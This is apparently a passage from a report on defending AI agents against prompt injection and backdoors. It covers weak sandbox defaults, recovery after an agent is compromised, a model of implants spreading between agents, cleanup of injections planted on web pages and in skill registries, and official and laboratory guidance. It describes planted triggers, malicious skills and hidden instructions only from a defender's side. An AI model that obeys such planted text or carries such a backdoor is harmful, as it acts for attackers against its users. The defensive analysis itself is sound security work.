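People often leave these protections off. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 public OpenClaw configurations and found access control on the agent's gateway in 51, limits on commands in three, and the sandbox in none. Access control determines who may call the agent, but planted text arrives in a session that is already authorised. Approvals also take time. One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on them before choosing a weaker setting. In another report, choosing "Always Allow" for one harmless command gave the agent access to the whole command line. A sandbox that is on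 by default, as the researchers recommend, needs much less attention than approvals.

### Recovery

Matsuoka advises cutting off a compromised agent's abilities before looking for the implant. The company revokes the agent's credentials, blocks outgoing traffic, turns off synchronisation and automatic forwarding, and makes shared storage read-only. None of these steps requires knowing the trigger. Investigators then save the logs and record hashes of the model, settings, skills and memory, because cleaning up first could destroy the evidence.

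The next step is to rebuild everything that could hold the implant. For a weight backdoor, that means replacing the model and everything derived from it. If the poison came from the pretraining corpus, the developer also has to remove it from that corpus.

If the implant is in the environment, the company has to rebuild the memory store, search index, saved summaries, skills and startup files. The notes have to come from records of known origin, not from a backup of the whole database. Staff then change the credentials, test the system, and gradually restore network and messaging access.

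Zhang and colleagues modelled how cleaned agents pick up an implant again when the attack spreads between agents. Suppose each compromised agent contacts *c* others per round and succeeds with probability *s*, while defenders clean a share *γ* of the compromised agents per round. If the outbreak continues, the share of agents compromised at any time settles at

$$
I^* = 1 - \frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1 + cs)}
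$$

With an assumed five contacts and the success rates they measured, cleaning 5% of compromised agents per round leaves 95% to 97% of all agents compromised. Cleaning half of them per round still leaves 37% to 58%. The outbreak ends only if

$$
\gamma > \frac{cs}{1+cs}
$$

which is 67% per round for the most resistant model and 81% for the least. These are not forecasts, but they do explain why Matsuoka would stop agents from exchanging messages and files before anyone starts to clean them.

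### Who cleans the shared web

A company can rebuild its own memory store, but it has to ask a website's owner to remove an instruction planted there. A few hundred requests could cover many of the known cases, since the affected pages that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were on only 285 hosts. But the site operators placed most of those injections themselves and have little reason to delete them. Takedown requests should work better for comments and job adverts posted by outsiders, because the site owner may not want them there either. Removing the original doesn't remove copies from crawl archives or an agent's memory.

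Search engines and crawlers can leave out planted text without the site owner's agreement. Text extraction already discards injections in server headers. Roughly three-quarters of the other injections in that study were invisible to readers, so a crawler that kept only visible text would remove most of them. Attackers could respond by making their injections visible. A filter at Common Crawl would protect every developer who uses its archive, but any filtering mistake would also affect all of them. The filter would not protect an agent that opens a page directly or receives a cloaked version.

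Registries have more control because they decide what to host. They removed the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but this doesn't uninstall copies people already have. Zhang and colleagues recommend that registries analyse every skill before publication, limit its permissions and require publishers to sign it. Such checks will miss some attacks, since three registries hosted malicious skills despite having their own security checks.

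Graf and colleagues suggest that site owners require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and use moderation tools that flag repeated comments. Many sites with comments run on a few platforms such as WordPress, so a change to one platform's default settings could reach far more pages than appeals to individual owners.

Site owners pay for moderation, but a trigger they miss may harm a stranger's agent or the users of a model trained years later. Owners have a reason to remove spam that annoys their readers, but not to look for hidden text that only software reads. A legal duty to find such text would be hard on small sites, which can't test their pages against every agent.

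AI developers profit from web text and can spread the cost of filtering over millions of customers, so they have the strongest reason to pay for cleaning the crawls they use. Registries and comment platforms can check content once for everyone. The company that deploys an agent should pay for isolation and approvals, since it decides what the agent may do. This division of costs is based on who has control and incentive, because none of the studies here estimates the costs.

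### Official guidance and the laboratories' view

David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be, and that language models may be a poor fit for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He advises companies to distrust products that claim to stop prompt injection, and to log model inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their wording, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it works.

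On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to TechInformed, the guidance tells organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data and give them more autonomy later. This limits the damage from triggers planted in the model's weights or in the environment while a company learns how its agents behave.

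The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has asked companies how they secure agents and measure that security, and MeriTalk reports that the request lists both hijacking and backdoor attacks as risks. NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers testing and security. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the initiative could eventually influence what buyers require from suppliers.

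The laboratories have been similarly cautious. Anthropic said in November 2025 that no browser agent was immune to prompt injection, and OpenAI said a month later that the problem, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Models have since become much more resistant, and Claude Opus 5 had a clean result in Anthropic's browser tests. But that result doesn't provide the guarantee that a database gets from keeping commands and data apart.
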